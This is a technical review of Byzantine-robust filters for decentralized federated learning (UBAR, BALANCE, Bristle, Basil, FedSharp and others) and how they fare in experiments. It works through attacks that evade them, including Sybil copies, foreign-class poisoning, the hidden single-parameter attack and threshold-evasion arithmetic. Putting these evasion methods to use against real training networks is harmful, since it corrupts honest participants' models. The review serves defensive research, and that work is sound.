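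To apply BALANCE to the five peers, we first add 10 to every value, which puts the honest models at 10, 10.2, 10.4 and 15 and the attacker's at 11. The shift is necessary because a peer whose only parameter is 0 has a norm of zero and would accept only exact copies of its own model. Adding 10 leaves all distances unchanged but changes which models BALANCE accepts, so the radius depends partly on something unrelated to how much the peers' data differ. The table shows the results of the test on the shifted values, using the radii from the start and end of training.

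| Peer's own model | Radius at the start | Accepted at the start | Radius at the end | Accepted at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 10.2, 10.4, attacker | 1.1 | 10.2, 10.4, attacker |
| 15 | 4.5 | attacker | 1.7 | none |

At the start, the peer at 10 averages the three accepted models to get 10.53 and moves to 10.27. The attacker does little harm here because its model is close to the honest ones. The peer at 15 accepts only the attacker's model and moves halfway towards it, to 13. This happens to bring the peer closer to the other honest peers, but it would also have accepted an attacker's model at 19 and moved away from them, to 17.

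With the radius from the end of training, the peer at 15 accepts no models, so the averaging formula, which divides by the number accepted, is undefined. The natural solution is for the peer to keep its own model and so train alone.

### When honest models settle at different points

The argument for shrinking the radius is that honest models move closer together as training converges, so a model that is still far away late in training is more likely to be malicious. This is plausible when peers have similar data. When their data differ, whether the models stay close depends on how strongly averaging counteracts local training.

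For example, suppose two honest peers have losses ½(x − 10)² and ½(x − 15)², no other neighbours and a learning rate of 0.1. Both start at 12.5. If they take one local step per round, they move to 12.25 and 12.75, about 4% apart. Each accepts the other's model, and averaging returns both to 12.5. The same gap recurs every round and is well inside even the final radius, so they keep accepting each other's models until the end.

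With five local steps per round, the two peers move to 11.48 and 13.52 before they compare models. The gap is now 18% of the lower peer's norm. This is within the radius at first, but the radius shrinks below 18% a little after halfway through training. The lower peer then rejects its neighbour's model and keeps its own. By the next round it has moved closer to 10, and the gap is too wide for the upper peer as well. From then on each peer trains alone, and they end up at 10 and 15. With a fixed radius of 30%, they would have kept accepting each other's models.

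A shrinking radius can separate honest peers permanently, because they drift further apart once they stop averaging their models. Fang, Zhang and colleagues saw a related effect when they varied κ. Peers rejected honest models and their error rose if the radius shrank too fast, and they accepted malicious models if c was too large. The convergence proofs by Fang, Zhang and colleagues assume i.i.d. data and use only the starting radius, so they don't show that shrinking the radius is safe when peers hold different data.

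Results with real models are more favourable than the two-peer example. In a test on handwritten digits without attackers, where each peer held only three of the ten digits, the worst peer's error was 10%, the same as with plain averaging. A peer that rejected every other model could not have reached that error, because it would have trained on only three digits. BALANCE also stayed robust when peers started from different models. But how close honest models stay depends on the amount of local training, the network and the task, so a radius that works in one setting may be too tight in another.

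Fang, Zhang and colleagues also tried two versions of the test. One used a fixed radius of 30% and performed about as well as the shrinking radius. The other accepted a model only if it was within that radius and no further away than the median neighbour, much like UBAR with ρ = 1/2. It did worse because it rejected many honest models.

Timing may explain the fixed radius's good result. BALANCE's radius is widest early in training, when attacks do more damage, and becomes strict only later. In a test on peers that used the coordinate-wise median, the worst peer's error was 55% when the attack ran only in the first half of training and 38% when it ran only in the second half.

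### Bristle samples at every distance

UBAR and BALANCE both have a distance cutoff, and an honest peer has no influence while its model is beyond it. Bristle's distance-based prioritizer has no cutoff. It limits how many models go on to the performance-based integrator, which tests each one on the receiving peer's own data and takes far more computation. Verbraeken and colleagues consider distance ineffective as a defence on its own, so they use it only to choose which models to test.

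In each round, the prioritizer works as follows.

1. It measures the distance from the peer's own output layer to each output layer the peer has received.
2. It sorts the received models by distance and splits them into three equal groups: near, middle and far.
3. It draws models at random from each group until it reaches a cap, which is 30 by default.

A setting α between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the α used in Dirichlet sampling) determines how much of the sample comes from each group. The near group supplies (1 − α)² of the sample, the middle group 2α(1 − α) and the far group α². With the default α = 0.4, these shares are 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, so a sample of 30 contains about 11 near, 14 middle and 5 far models.

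| α | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 11 | 14 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The middle group supplies the largest share when α is between 1/3 and 2/3. This fits the distances Verbraeken and colleagues measured between real models, where very near and very far models seemed more likely to be malicious. They suggest emphasizing the middle group when there are many attackers and accuracy is clearly too low.

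The prioritizer includes distant models because some come from honest peers with different data and may contain what the peer can't learn from its own samples. Suppose a peer receives 90 models, 30 in each group. An honest model in the far group then has a 5 in 30 chance of selection, or one in six. The peer draws a new sample every round, so the chance of at least one selection over 12 rounds is 89%, and over the 300 rounds of a Bristle experiment the model would be selected about 50 times. With ρ = 0.4, UBAR would never select it, because it would keep only the 36 nearest models.

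Verbraeken and colleagues recommend raising α when honest models are likely to be far apart, either because the peers' data differ strongly or because slower peers send models with much less training than others. They recommend lowering α when developers expect more attackers. These recommendations conflict when a network has both very different data and many attackers.

The sample can still contain malicious models because the draw within each group is random. If 30 of the 90 models are malicious and spread evenly over the three groups, about 10 of them are sampled. Attackers can also choose their distance, and if they place all their models in the middle group, they get 14 of the 30 places in the sample. The integrator then has to deal with the malicious models that were sampled.

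The published accuracy results give little evidence of how well this sampling works. In the experiments with ten peers, each peer receives at most nine models, far below the cap of 30, so all of them go on to the integrator. The prioritizer makes a difference only in larger neighbourhoods. Verbraeken and colleagues showed that it keeps the running time nearly constant there as more peers connect, but this does not show how it affects accuracy.

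### Crowding out honest models

Attackers can also exploit distance-based selection by sending a peer a copy of its own model, which they know under the standard threat model. The copy is at distance zero from the peer's model and has the same loss. It can't corrupt the peer, but it can take the place of an honest model.

UBAR is especially vulnerable to attackers that send a peer copies of its own model. A peer with ten neighbours and ρ = 0.4 shortlists the four closest models, so four attackers that send copies fill the shortlist. The copies also pass the loss test, which accepts models that do at least as well as the peer's own. The peer then averages its model with itself and in effect trains alone, even though six of its neighbours are honest and ρ, its estimate of the honest share, was too low rather than too high.

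BALANCE doesn't fix the number of models a peer accepts, so copies don't displace honest models, but they do reduce the honest models' weight. If a peer accepts six honest models and no others, those six have a combined weight of half in its new model. Their combined weight drops to 0.3 with four copies added, and below 0.05 with 60 copies from Sybils.

In Bristle, copies fill the near group and push honest models towards the far one. If 60 honest peers and 600 Sybils send models to the same peer, and the Sybils all send copies, each of the three groups holds 220 models. The far group contains all 60 honest models and 160 copies, so the five draws from it yield 1.4 honest models on average. The integrator can reject bad models, but it can't recover honest ones that the prioritizer left out. Bristle's threat model allows any number of Sybils, so the prioritizer could become its weak point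 in large open networks.

### Adding a distance between datasets

*Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping*, by Sun, Liu and colleagues, presents DFL-Dual, which adds information about the neighbours' data to the distance between models. A peer makes a small artificial dataset for each neighbour, starting with random samples and adjusting them until training on them would change the model in roughly the way the neighbour's training did. It then compares these datasets by their Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one set would have to move to match the other. The combined distance between two peers is a weighted sum of this data distance and the ordinary distance between their models, up to a maximum.

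The peer uses the combined distances to score how much each model diverges from the others, then splits the models into two groups by score. It keeps the group whose models are, on average, more similar in direction to its own model. The peer's own model is again the reference, but only for choosing between the groups.

Sun and colleagues tested the method against attackers that planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give an answer of the attacker's choice. On handwritten digits, one attack succeeded on 0.5% of the images with the trigger, compared with 100% under plain averaging. The success rate stayed low even when eight of ten peers were malicious and the honest peers' data differed strongly. Without the data distance, the "A Little Is Enough" attack succeeded on 96% of the trigger images on handwritten digits, compared with 0.6% when the distance was included. On CIFAR-10,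 removing the distance made almost no difference, and the attack succeeded on less than 5% of the trigger images either way.

An honest peer with unusual data is likely to stand out by both measures, since its artificial dataset will be unusual too. DFL-Dual could still put it in the rejected group. But in a test with ten honest peers whose data differed strongly, the method converged about as well as plain averaging, so any such rejections did little harm there.

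## How does a peer test received models on its own data?

A peer can test a received model by measuring its loss on some of the peer's own training samples. A server in federated learning often cannot do this because it has no labelled examples. The test exposes many malicious models that a distance-based filter would accept. But the loss also depends on the testing peer's data, so a model from an honest peer can fail because that peer holds different data.

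### Testing whole models

In the second stage of UBAR, as Guo and colleagues define it, a peer tests the models it has shortlisted by distance. It draws a random batch of its training data and computes the loss of its own model and of each shortlisted model on that batch. It then averages the shortlisted models whose loss is no higher than its own. If there are none, it takes the shortlisted model with the lowest loss. The peer therefore always uses at least one neighbour's model, even if that model is much worse than its own.

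The comparison favours the peer's own model, which has trained on the same dataset in earlier rounds. A neighbour's model has never trained on these samples and may have a slightly higher loss even if it is just as good on new data. Verbraeken and colleagues avoid this problem in Bristle by setting test samples aside and never training on them.

*Basil* (Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr, 2021) relies on the loss test alone. Peers form a ring and train one after another. On its turn, each peer tests the latest models from the S peers before it on one batch and keeps only the model with the lowest loss. It then takes a gradient step from that model and sends the result to the next S peers. Because the peer does not average the models, a single bad choice replaces its whole model.

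This works only if at least one of the S stored models comes from an honest peer. Setting S to b + 1, where b is the largest possible number of Byzantine peers, guarantees this. A smaller S is usually enough because the order of the ring is random. With 100 peers, 33 of them Byzantine, and S = 10, the probability that the ring contains ten Byzantine peers in a row is at most about 1 in 1,900.

Basil's convergence proof assumes i.i.d. data. Under that assumption, Elkordy and colleagues show that the most recent honest model has the lowest expected loss, older honest models come next, and all Byzantine models come last. This ranking can't hold for every Byzantine model, since an attacker could send a copy of the best honest one. An exact copy would do no harm, but in the hidden attack, described below, the attacker sends a near copy.

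### Why honest models fail the test

Suppose a peer has only the digits 0 to 4. The loss on one sample is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct digit. The values of p in the table are made up but plausible, and are assumed to be the same for every sample.

| Model | p on the peer's samples | Loss | At least as good as the peer's own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The peer's own | 0.90 | 0.11 | – |
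| Honest, trained on all ten digits | 0.80 | 0.22 | no |
| Untrained, equal probability for all digits | 0.10 | 2.30 | no |
| Honest, trained on 5 to 9 | 0.01 | 4.61 | no |
| Malicious, correct on 0 to 4, wrong on 5 to 9 | 0.91 | 0.09 | yes |

The honest model trained on the other five digits does worse than an untrained one. Its training data had no digits from 0 to 4, so it learned to give them almost no probability. If the peer relaxed the test enough to admit this model, it would also admit the untrained model and many malicious ones. The model trained on all ten digits also fails, although it is the most useful in the table to a peer that wants to recognize every digit. Only a malicious model passes, because all its errors are on digits that the peer can't test.

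The test is weakest when a peer has data from only one class. If a peer has only pictures of cats, a model that labels every image "cat" has a very low loss on its data. An attacker can easily send such a model, and even a network with random parameters can pass if it happens to favour that class.

Elkordy and colleagues tested this case by sorting CIFAR-10 by class and giving each of 100 peers data from only one class. Basil and UBAR both failed completely when the Byzantine peers sent random parameters or flipped the signs of whole layers. Elkordy and colleagues conclude that a loss test is "not meaningful" with such data, because a high loss can come from an attack or from training on a different class.

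They also suggest that a UBAR peer may reject every neighbour and end up with only its own model. This differs slightly from the rule as Guo and colleagues define it, in which a peer that rejects all its neighbours still takes the best shortlisted model. That model is likely to come from a peer with the same class, so the peer that takes it would still learn little about the other nine classes.

### Using the loss to find similar peers

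The loss test tends to select models trained on similar data, which is useful if each peer only wants a good model for its own data. *Decentralized federated learning of deep neural networks on non-iid data* (Onoszko, Karlsson and colleagues, 2021) uses the test this way in a two-phase method called PENS (Performance-Based Neighbor Selection).

1. Peers send their models to randomly chosen peers. Whenever a peer has received ten models, it computes their losses on its training data, merges the two with the lowest loss and trains the result. After 200 rounds, it lists the peers whose models it merged more often than it would have by chance.
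2. From then on, the peer exchanges models only with the peers on its list and takes a plain average of what it receives.

In one experiment, half of the 100 peers had upside-down CIFAR-10 images. PENS mostly matched peers with others whose images had the same orientation. It reached 57.8% accuracy, compared with 58.1% when peers were told from the start which others had similar data and 54.7% with random gossip. A received model's loss on a peer's own data is therefore a good indicator of similar data, at least for differences as large as a 180-degree rotation. Choosing too few models from each sample can make a peer keep choosing the same few partners and miss others with similar data.

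Onoszko and colleagues did not include attackers, and PENS would offer little protection against one that sends good models during the first phase to get onto other peers' lists. Peers no longer test models in the second phase, so the attacker can then send anything. PENS also makes it harder for a peer to learn unfamiliar classes, because it tends to leave out the peers whose models could help.

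### Frozen layers in Bristle

Bristle's performance-based integrator tests a received model on each class separately. A peer can then use what the model has learned about threes, for example, and ignore what it has learned about eights, instead of accepting or rejecting the whole model.

This requires a network that peers can divide by class. A neural network processes an image in layers, and only the last one, the output layer, produces a score for each class. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of features h, and the score for class c is

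z_c = w_c · h + b_c

The numbers in w_c and b_c belong only to class c, so Verbraeken and colleagues call them class-specific parameters. If two peers had trained their earlier layers separately, the same position in h could stand for a curve in one network and an edge in the other, and one peer's parameters for threes would be useless to the other. Bristle therefore gives every peer the same earlier layers and freezes them. Peers train and exchange only the output layer.

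The frozen layers come from a network pre-trained on a larger dataset with similar basic features. For the experiments on handwritten digits, Verbraeken and colleagues used a dataset of handwritten letters. Pre-training also greatly speeds up learning. Developers can include the layers in the app or offer them on a trusted server. Attackers then can't alter these layers by sending models, but every peer has to trust whoever supplied them. Developers must also know the number of classes in advance.

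Freezing the layers also limits catastrophic forgetting, in which training on some classes overwrites parameters that the network uses for others. The idea of updating classes selectively comes from CWR*, an algorithm for training one network on a sequence of tasks.

### From test scores to weights

The integrator receives up to 30 output layers from the prioritizer and processes them in four steps.

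First, the peer computes an F1 score for each familiar class, both for its own output layer and for each received one. The F1 score counts two kinds of error:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the digit 3, TP is the number of threes that the model recognizes, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of other digits that it classifies as threes. If a model recognizes eight of ten threes and classifies two other digits as threes, its score is 16/(16 + 2 + 2) = 0.8. The default is ten test samples per class, which makes the scores rather coarse. One more missed three would lower this score to 0.74.

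These scores are good evidence only if samples within each class follow the same distribution at every peer, as Bristle assumes. Verbraeken and colleagues say that two of Bristle's most notable limitations are that it cannot handle differences within a class and that it needs a suitable pre-training dataset.

Second, the peer computes a certainty score for each received model, as a rough estimate of how likely the model is to be benign. It takes the model's three best F1 scores on familiar classes and subtracts their standard deviation from their mean, with a minimum of zero. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the certainty is about 0.72. The peer uses only the best three scores because a benign model may be bad at classes its sender doesn't have.

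Third, the peer gives each familiar class of each received model a weight. With the published settings, the formulas are

s = (10 × (received F1 − own F1))³

weight = max(0, 10/(1 + e^(−s/100)) − 4) × certainty

If the received model scores lower than the peer's own on a class, s is minus infinity and the weight for that class is zero.

Suppose the peer's own F1 score for threes is 0.5 and the received model's is 0.9. Then s = (0.4 × 10)³ = 64, and the weight before certainty is 10/(1 + e^(−0.64)) − 4, or about 2.55. Multiplying this by the certainty of 0.72 gives a final weight of about 1.83.

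| Received F1 minus own F1 | s | Weight before certainty |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | −∞ | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 1.20 |
| 0.4 | 64 | 2.55 |
| 0.6 | 216 | 4.97 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 6.00 |

Because of the cube, a small advantage hardly changes the weight but a large one raises it a lot, which helps a peer with a poor model catch up quickly. The weight drops from 1 to 0 as soon as the received model scores lower than the peer's own. With ten test samples per class, a single misread digit can therefore decide whether an honest model contributes to a class at all.

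Fourth, the peer replaces its parameters for each class with a weighted average of its own and the received ones. The pseudocode does not specify the weight of the peer's own parameters. If it is 1, the weight an equally good model with full certainty would get, the received parameters in the example have 1.83/2.83, or about 65%, of the total weight in the average for threes.

Most whole-model tests would reject a model that is excellent at recognizing threes but useless at recognizing twos. Bristle can use the model's parameters for threes and ignore those for twos, although the poor score on twos may lower the certainty and therefore the weight Bristle gives the parameters for threes.

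### Classes the peer can't test

A peer with no sevens can't compute an F1 score for sevens. Bristle therefore assumes that a model that does well on familiar classes is probably good on foreign ones too. The peer adds up the model's values of s for all familiar classes, puts the sum into the same formula and multiplies the result by the certainty. This gives a single weight, which the peer uses for all of that model's foreign classes.

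The published description leaves it unclear what happens when a model does worse on even one familiar class. The pseudocode sets s to minus infinity for that class and passes it unchanged to the function that computes the foreign weight. If that function sums every score, the total is minus infinity and the foreign weight would be zero, however well the model did on the other familiar classes. The function may leave out the infinite scores, but the text says only that the peer adds up "the scores of all familiar classes".

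The difference matters in the experiment where peer i has the four digits from i to i + 3. Peer 0 has 0 to 3, and every other peer lacks at least one of these digits. Once peer 0 has learned its own digits, each honest model it receives will probably do worse on at least one of them. Under the strict reading, peer 0 would then give zero foreign weight to all nine neighbours and learn almost nothing about the digits 4 to 9. But Bristle was 2.3 times as accurate as the most resilient earlier methods when classes were non-i.i.d., so its peers presumably learned foreign digits. This suggests the software follows the lenient reading.

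Even under the lenient reading, certainty limits which neighbours peer 0 can learn from. Suppose, for simplicity, that every honest model has an F1 score of 0.9 on the digits in its sender's data and 0 on all others.

| Neighbours of peer 0 | Digits shared with peer 0 | Three best F1 scores | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 3 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 2 and 8 | 2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.18 |
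| 3 and 7 | 1 | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

At first, peer 0 can learn the digit 4 from peer 1 and the digit 9 from peer 9. It can also learn a little about 4, 5, 8 and 9 from peers 2 and 8. Peers 4, 5 and 6 have the most new information for peer 0, but it gives them no weight. Knowledge of sixes and sevens has to reach peer 0 through other peers, much as C's number reached A through B in plain gossip. If peers formed two groups with no digits in common, as in the dumbbell experiment, the peers in each group would start with zero certainty in the other group's models.

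Developers can loosen this requirement by basing the certainty on fewer than three classes. According to Verbraeken and colleagues, this makes it easier to learn foreign classes but reduces robustness.

### Poisoning only the foreign classes

An attacker can exploit the indirect evidence by training an output layer that recognizes the digits 0 to 3 at least as well as peer 0's, then swapping the parameters for 7 and 8. The swap doesn't change the F1 scores for 0 to 3, because it only exchanges the model's outputs for 7 and 8. Peer 0 gives the model a positive weight on sevens and eights under either reading of the pseudocode.

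Verbraeken and colleagues acknowledge that a higher foreign weight helps a peer learn new classes but also gives more influence to a malicious model that does well on familiar classes and badly on foreign ones. Bristle's threat model rules out access to the peer's private samples, but the attack doesn't need it. Anyone with labelled digits can train a model to do well on the familiar classes, and the models that the peer sends out give a good idea of which classes those are.

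Adding up the values of s makes the attack stronger. Suppose peer 0's own F1 score is 0.6 on each of its four digits and the attacker's is 0.9. Each familiar class has an s of 27, which gives a weight of 1.67 before certainty. For the foreign classes, the sum is 108 and the weight is 3.46. With a certainty of 0.9, the attacker's final weight on sevens and eights is about 3.1. An honest neighbour that shares three digits with the peer and scores 0.6 on each would get a weight of 0.6 under the lenient reading and zero under the strict one. The attacker thus has at least five times the honest neighbour's influence on the classes that peer 0 can't check.

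The label-flipping attack in the Bristle experiments is easier to detect because it shifts every label, so the model fails on familiar classes too. The peer can rule out the more selective attack by setting all foreign weights to zero, but then it cannot learn foreign classes from its neighbours.

The test can also miss false positives for classes the peer does hold. If a model labels every seven as a three, a peer without sevens can't count these errors. The F1 score it computes for threes stays the same, so the peer may copy parameters that work only as long as no sevens appear.

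### Giving every peer something to test with

Elkordy and colleagues address the cause of the problem by giving peers samples of the classes they lack. In their method, Anonymous Cyclic Data Sharing, each peer anonymously shares a small part of its data before training, choosing data it does not consider sensitive, such as photos of landmarks.

The peers split into groups, each arranged in a ring. The first peer sends a batch of samples to the second, which adds a batch of its own, shuffles everything and passes it on. When the collection returns, each peer removes its old batch, stores the rest and adds a new batch. Finally, one peer from each group sends that group's samples to all the other groups.

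In the experiment where each of 100 peers had 500 images of a single class, every peer shared 5% of its data, or 25 images. Each peer therefore received 99 × 25 = 2,475 images, almost five times as many as it already had and about 250 per class. It could then test models on all ten classes and train on much more varied data. Basil withstood random parameters and flipped signs once peers shared data, but the experiment does not separate the effect of better testing from that of better training.

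Elkordy and colleagues present the method as protection against software and hardware faults when data are non-i.i.d. A malicious peer could do worse by sharing images with wrong labels. Honest peers would then test models on poisoned samples, and anonymity would make those samples hard to trace. The anonymity is also incomplete, because the second peer knows who sent the first batch in the first round, and colluding peers can learn more. Peers can reduce the first-round exposure by using batches of one sample, but this requires more rounds.

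### The hidden attack

A malicious model can also be hard to detect when the peer has samples of every class. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) describes an attack on robust rules that guarantee that training converges, but not that it converges to a good model. The malicious peer sends the mean of the honest models with one parameter changed by a large amount.

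The attack gets past distance-based filters because distance combines small differences across all parameters. The network that Elkordy and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 has 117,706 parameters. Suppose each parameter of an honest model typically differs from the mean of the honest models by 0.01. The whole model is then about 0.01 × √117,706 = 3.43 away from the mean. An attacker can shift one parameter by 3.43, which is 343 times the typical difference, and leave the rest at the mean. Its model is then no further from the mean than an honest model.

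Early in training, honest models are less alike and the attack works less well. Elkordy and colleagues therefore had the attackers in their experiments behave honestly for the first 20 rounds.

Guo et al. and Elkordy et al. found that loss tests resisted the hidden attack on i.i.d. data. However, *FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh et al., 2026) found that Basil often chose the attackers' models when peers communicated over noisy wireless links. The noise may explain the difference. Every transmission slightly changes the parameters, and these errors build up as models pass from peer to peer. An attacker that averages many honest models cancels much of this noise. Shifting one parameter often barely raises the loss, so the malicious model can have a lower loss than any honest one.

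The noise can become considerable. In the experiments, each link added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every parameter. Sinha and colleagues estimate that the variance of the accumulated noise settles at about

σ² / (2qηh)

where σ² is the variance of the noise on one link, q is the number of models that a peer averages, η is the learning rate and h measures how sharply the loss curves. By round 500, the learning rate had fallen to about 0.0019. With h = 1, the value used in the experiments, and q = 1, as in Basil, the standard deviation is about 0.16, or 16 times the noise from one link. If a peer averages 33 models, the standard deviation drops to 0.028. But averaging more models can also let in more attackers.

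### Screening, ranking and averaging in FedSharp

FedSharp keeps Basil's ring but lets each peer store the models of the 2b peers before it, at least b of which are honest. In the experiments, 33 of 100 peers were Byzantine, so each peer stored 66 models. Each peer then combined its stored models in three steps.

The first step, peak screening, looks for models whose difference from the others is concentrated in a few parameters. The peer computes the coordinate-wise median m of the stored models and subtracts it from each received model x to get v = x − m. It then calculates the peak ratio

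R = √d × (largest entry of v, ignoring signs) / ‖v‖

where d is the number of parameters. R is 1 if all parameters differ from the median by the same amount and √d if only one differs. For random noise spread over all parameters, R is about √(2 ln d). FedSharp rejects models with an R above 2.5 times this value.

For the CIFAR-10 network, noise gives an R of about 4.8, the threshold is 12.1 and the maximum is 343. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 affects all parameters on the way to the peer, the model with one parameter shifted by 3.43 has an R of about 243 and fails the test. With the same noise, an attacker could shift a single parameter by only about 0.12 without exceeding the threshold, so the screening cuts the largest possible shift by a factor of almost 30.

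In the second step, the peer computes the loss of each remaining model on a batch of its own data and keeps the b models with the lowest loss (b = 33 in the experiments). This removes models made of random parameters, which pass the peak screening because their differences are spread out. In the third step, the peer takes the plain average of the models it kept. Basil's rule is the same loss ranking with b = 1.

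The attackers' share of this average fell to about 2% under the hidden attack on handwritten digits, although a third of all peers were Byzantine. The peer then starts training from the average, with a penalty for moving too far from it to counteract drift towards the peer's own classes. A second penalty makes the model less sensitive to the remaining noise.

Peak screening targets attacks that concentrate their change in a few parameters. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over about 810 of the 117,706 parameters (0.7%), R drops below the threshold even without any noise. The "A Little Is Enough" attack changes many parameters slightly, so it would probably pass the screening, and the loss test would have to detect it. Sinha and colleagues tested only random parameters and the hidden attack.

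The median can also fail in the worst case, when exactly half of the stored models are malicious. The usual median can then lie halfway between an honest value and a malicious one, so attackers can move it as far as they like. This is very unlikely when attackers are placed at random, since a peer in the experiments had on average 22 malicious models among its 66. Sinha and colleagues point out that storing one more model guarantees an honest majority.

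When peers hold different data, the loss ranking has the same bias as Basil's, because models from peers with similar classes tend to have the lowest losses. Averaging 33 models instead of choosing one makes it more likely that some come from peers with other classes. The experiments used moderately non-i.i.d. data (Dirichlet sampling with α = 0.5), and Sinha and colleagues leave the drop in accuracy on strongly non-i.i.d. data to future research.

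## How well do these filters work in experiments?

Researchers have tested these filters mainly on small image datasets split among simulated peers. The table lists the main tests, each run by the filter's designers. MNIST is the standard dataset of handwritten digits.

| Filter | Year | Datasets | Network | Attackers | Honest peers' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 2021 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 30 honest peers, each pair linked with probability 0.4 | 10% to 50% | i.i.d. |
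| Bristle | 2021 | MNIST | 10 peers, all linked; 100 peers with few links | usually 50% | i.i.d.; 2, 4 or 6 digits per peer |
| Basil | 2021 | mainly CIFAR-10 | ring of 100 peers | 33% | i.i.d.; one class per peer |
| BALANCE | 2024 | MNIST and four others | usually 20 peers with 10 neighbours each | usually 20% | mostly one class per peer; three classes per peer |
| FedSharp | 2026 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | ring of 100 peers with noisy links | 33% | i.i.d.; Dirichlet, α = 0.5 |

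### UBAR on i.i.d. data

Guo and colleagues started with 30 honest peers and added enough attackers to make up 10%, 30% or 50% of the network. The attackers sent random parameters, flipped the signs of their parameters, or used the hidden attack, which changes a single parameter by a large amount. The researchers judged each filter by the lowest accuracy among the honest peers. UBAR produced a good model in every case. The hidden attack defeated Krum, the median, BRIDGE and Bulyan (which combines Krum with a median) when half the peers were malicious, and on CIFAR-10 it defeated the median and BRIDGE even when only 10% were.

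Even without attackers, the median did not converge in a network of 50 honest peers, and neither the median nor BRIDGE produced a correct model when the link probability was 0.6. Part of UBAR's lead therefore came from how poorly these two rules worked in this setup.

Ghavamipour, Zhao and colleagues (2024) retested MOZI, the earlier version of UBAR, as a baseline for their own encrypted method in *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation for Decentralized Learning with Byzantine-Robustness*. They also used i.i.d. data split among ten peers. The table gives their accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The ranges for two attackers cover label flipping, flipped signs, random noise and scaled-up parameters. In the tests with four attackers, the attackers mixed these methods.

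| Rule | No attackers | 2 of 10 malicious | 4 of 10 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 84.2 | 13.4–60.3 | 10.2 |
| Krum | 82.2 | 73.0–74.3 | 73.5 |
| Median | 83.5 | 77.6–82.6 | 80.8 |
| BRIDGE | 83.3 | 81.3–81.9 | 80.1 |
| MOZI | 83.4 | 81.6–82.6 | 79.5 |

MOZI again performed well, but BRIDGE did about as well, and the median did slightly better against four attackers. The attacks Ghavamipour and colleagues used are cruder than the hidden attack, which they did not test. MOZI's advantage was clearer on MNIST, where its accuracy stayed above 94% with up to 80% of the peers malicious. Krum fell to about 86% and BRIDGE to about 88% before attackers made up half the network.

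### Bristle with four digits per peer

In 2021, Verbraeken and colleagues compared Bristle with MOZI, plain averaging, the median, Krum and BRIDGE on non-i.i.d. data. Ten peers, all linked to one another, trained on MNIST for 300 rounds. All six rules used layers pre-trained on handwritten letters, because pre-training helped so much that a comparison without it would have meant little. The results are mostly shown as curves of average accuracy over all peers, with few exact figures.

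With i.i.d. data and half the peers malicious, most rules withstood most attacks. Label flipping defeated only plain averaging, and added noise defeated plain averaging and the median. An attack designed against Krum defeated Krum but barely slowed the others. Bristle withstood all of these and the trimmed-mean attack.

When each peer held only four of the ten digits, Krum and MOZI never reached a good accuracy, even without attackers, and BRIDGE and the median learned much more slowly than before. Plain averaging and Bristle both exceeded 90%, so Bristle had little advantage in accuracy when all peers were honest. With half the peers malicious, Bristle was the only rule that did well under all four attacks. Plain averaging reached 87% early in the attack on Krum but could not withstand it.

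This was a hard test for the other rules. A peer had nine neighbours, five of them malicious, so the median, Krum and BRIDGE lacked the honest majority they rely on. Verbraeken and colleagues also configured BRIDGE for four attackers, so for each parameter it dropped the four highest and four lowest of the nine values received and averaged the remaining one with the peer's own. They mention no other setting for the runs without attackers. If they used the same one there, BRIDGE discarded eight of every nine honest values, which would help explain its slow learning.

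### Why MOZI stopped at local accuracy

When each peer had data for four digits, MOZI was equally accurate with and without label-flipping attackers, but it was never more accurate than a peer could become by training only on its own data.

Both results follow from its loss test. Take peer 0, which has the digits 0 to 3. A label-flipped model calls zeros ones and ones twos, so it has a very high loss on all four digits and fails the test. Peer 1 is honest and has the digits 1 to 4, so it shares three digits with peer 0 but has never seen a zero. Suppose its model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 on ones, twos and threes, and 0.01 on zeros. Its average loss on peer 0's data is then

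(3 × 0.105 + 4.605)/4 ≈ 1.23

compared with about 0.11 for peer 0's own model if that gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 throughout. Peer 1's model fails by a wide margin, although it is among the most similar that peer 0 receives. Models from peers with fewer digits in common do even worse.

When a MOZI peer rejects every shortlisted model, it still uses the one with the lowest loss, but it evidently learned too little about new digits this way. The attackers could not lower its accuracy because it made so little use of other peers' models.

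In Bristle's best-known result, Verbraeken and colleagues report 95% accuracy under attack, and 2.3 times the accuracy of the most resilient earlier methods on non-i.i.d. data. Dividing 95 by 2.3 gives about 41, which is close to the accuracy of local training, since a peer that recognizes only its own four digits can label about 40% of the MNIST test images correctly. The factor of 2.3 therefore seems to measure how much Bristle's peers gained from collaborating at all. It would be smaller if each peer started with more digits, or if the test counted only the digits a peer already had.

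### More attackers, fewer digits and fewer links

Verbraeken and colleagues then varied the conditions, using label flipping throughout. With four digits per peer, a single attacker among the ten peers significantly damaged the accuracy of the other rules. MOZI's accuracy was stable with one and with three attackers, but as low as usual. Bristle's accuracy rose quickly for every share of attackers they tested.

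In another test, three of the ten peers were malicious, and each peer held two digits in one case and six in the other. Plain averaging and BRIDGE failed in both cases. Krum did better with six digits than with two, and the median did fairly well even with two. Bristle was the most accurate in both cases but did worse with two digits than with six.

Bristle's certainty score may explain this drop. If the digits overlap as before, a peer with two digits shares one digit with each of two neighbours and none with the rest. Under the earlier simplification, an honest model scores 0.9 on its sender's digits and 0 on all others. A model from one of those two neighbours would therefore score 0.9 on one of the peer's digits and 0 on the other, so the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.45. The certainty would then be zero, and no honest neighbour would get any weight. With six digits per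 peer, any two peers share at least two, and every honest model gets some weight. Real scores are less extreme, and raising the 0 to 0.1 already gives a certainty of 0.1.

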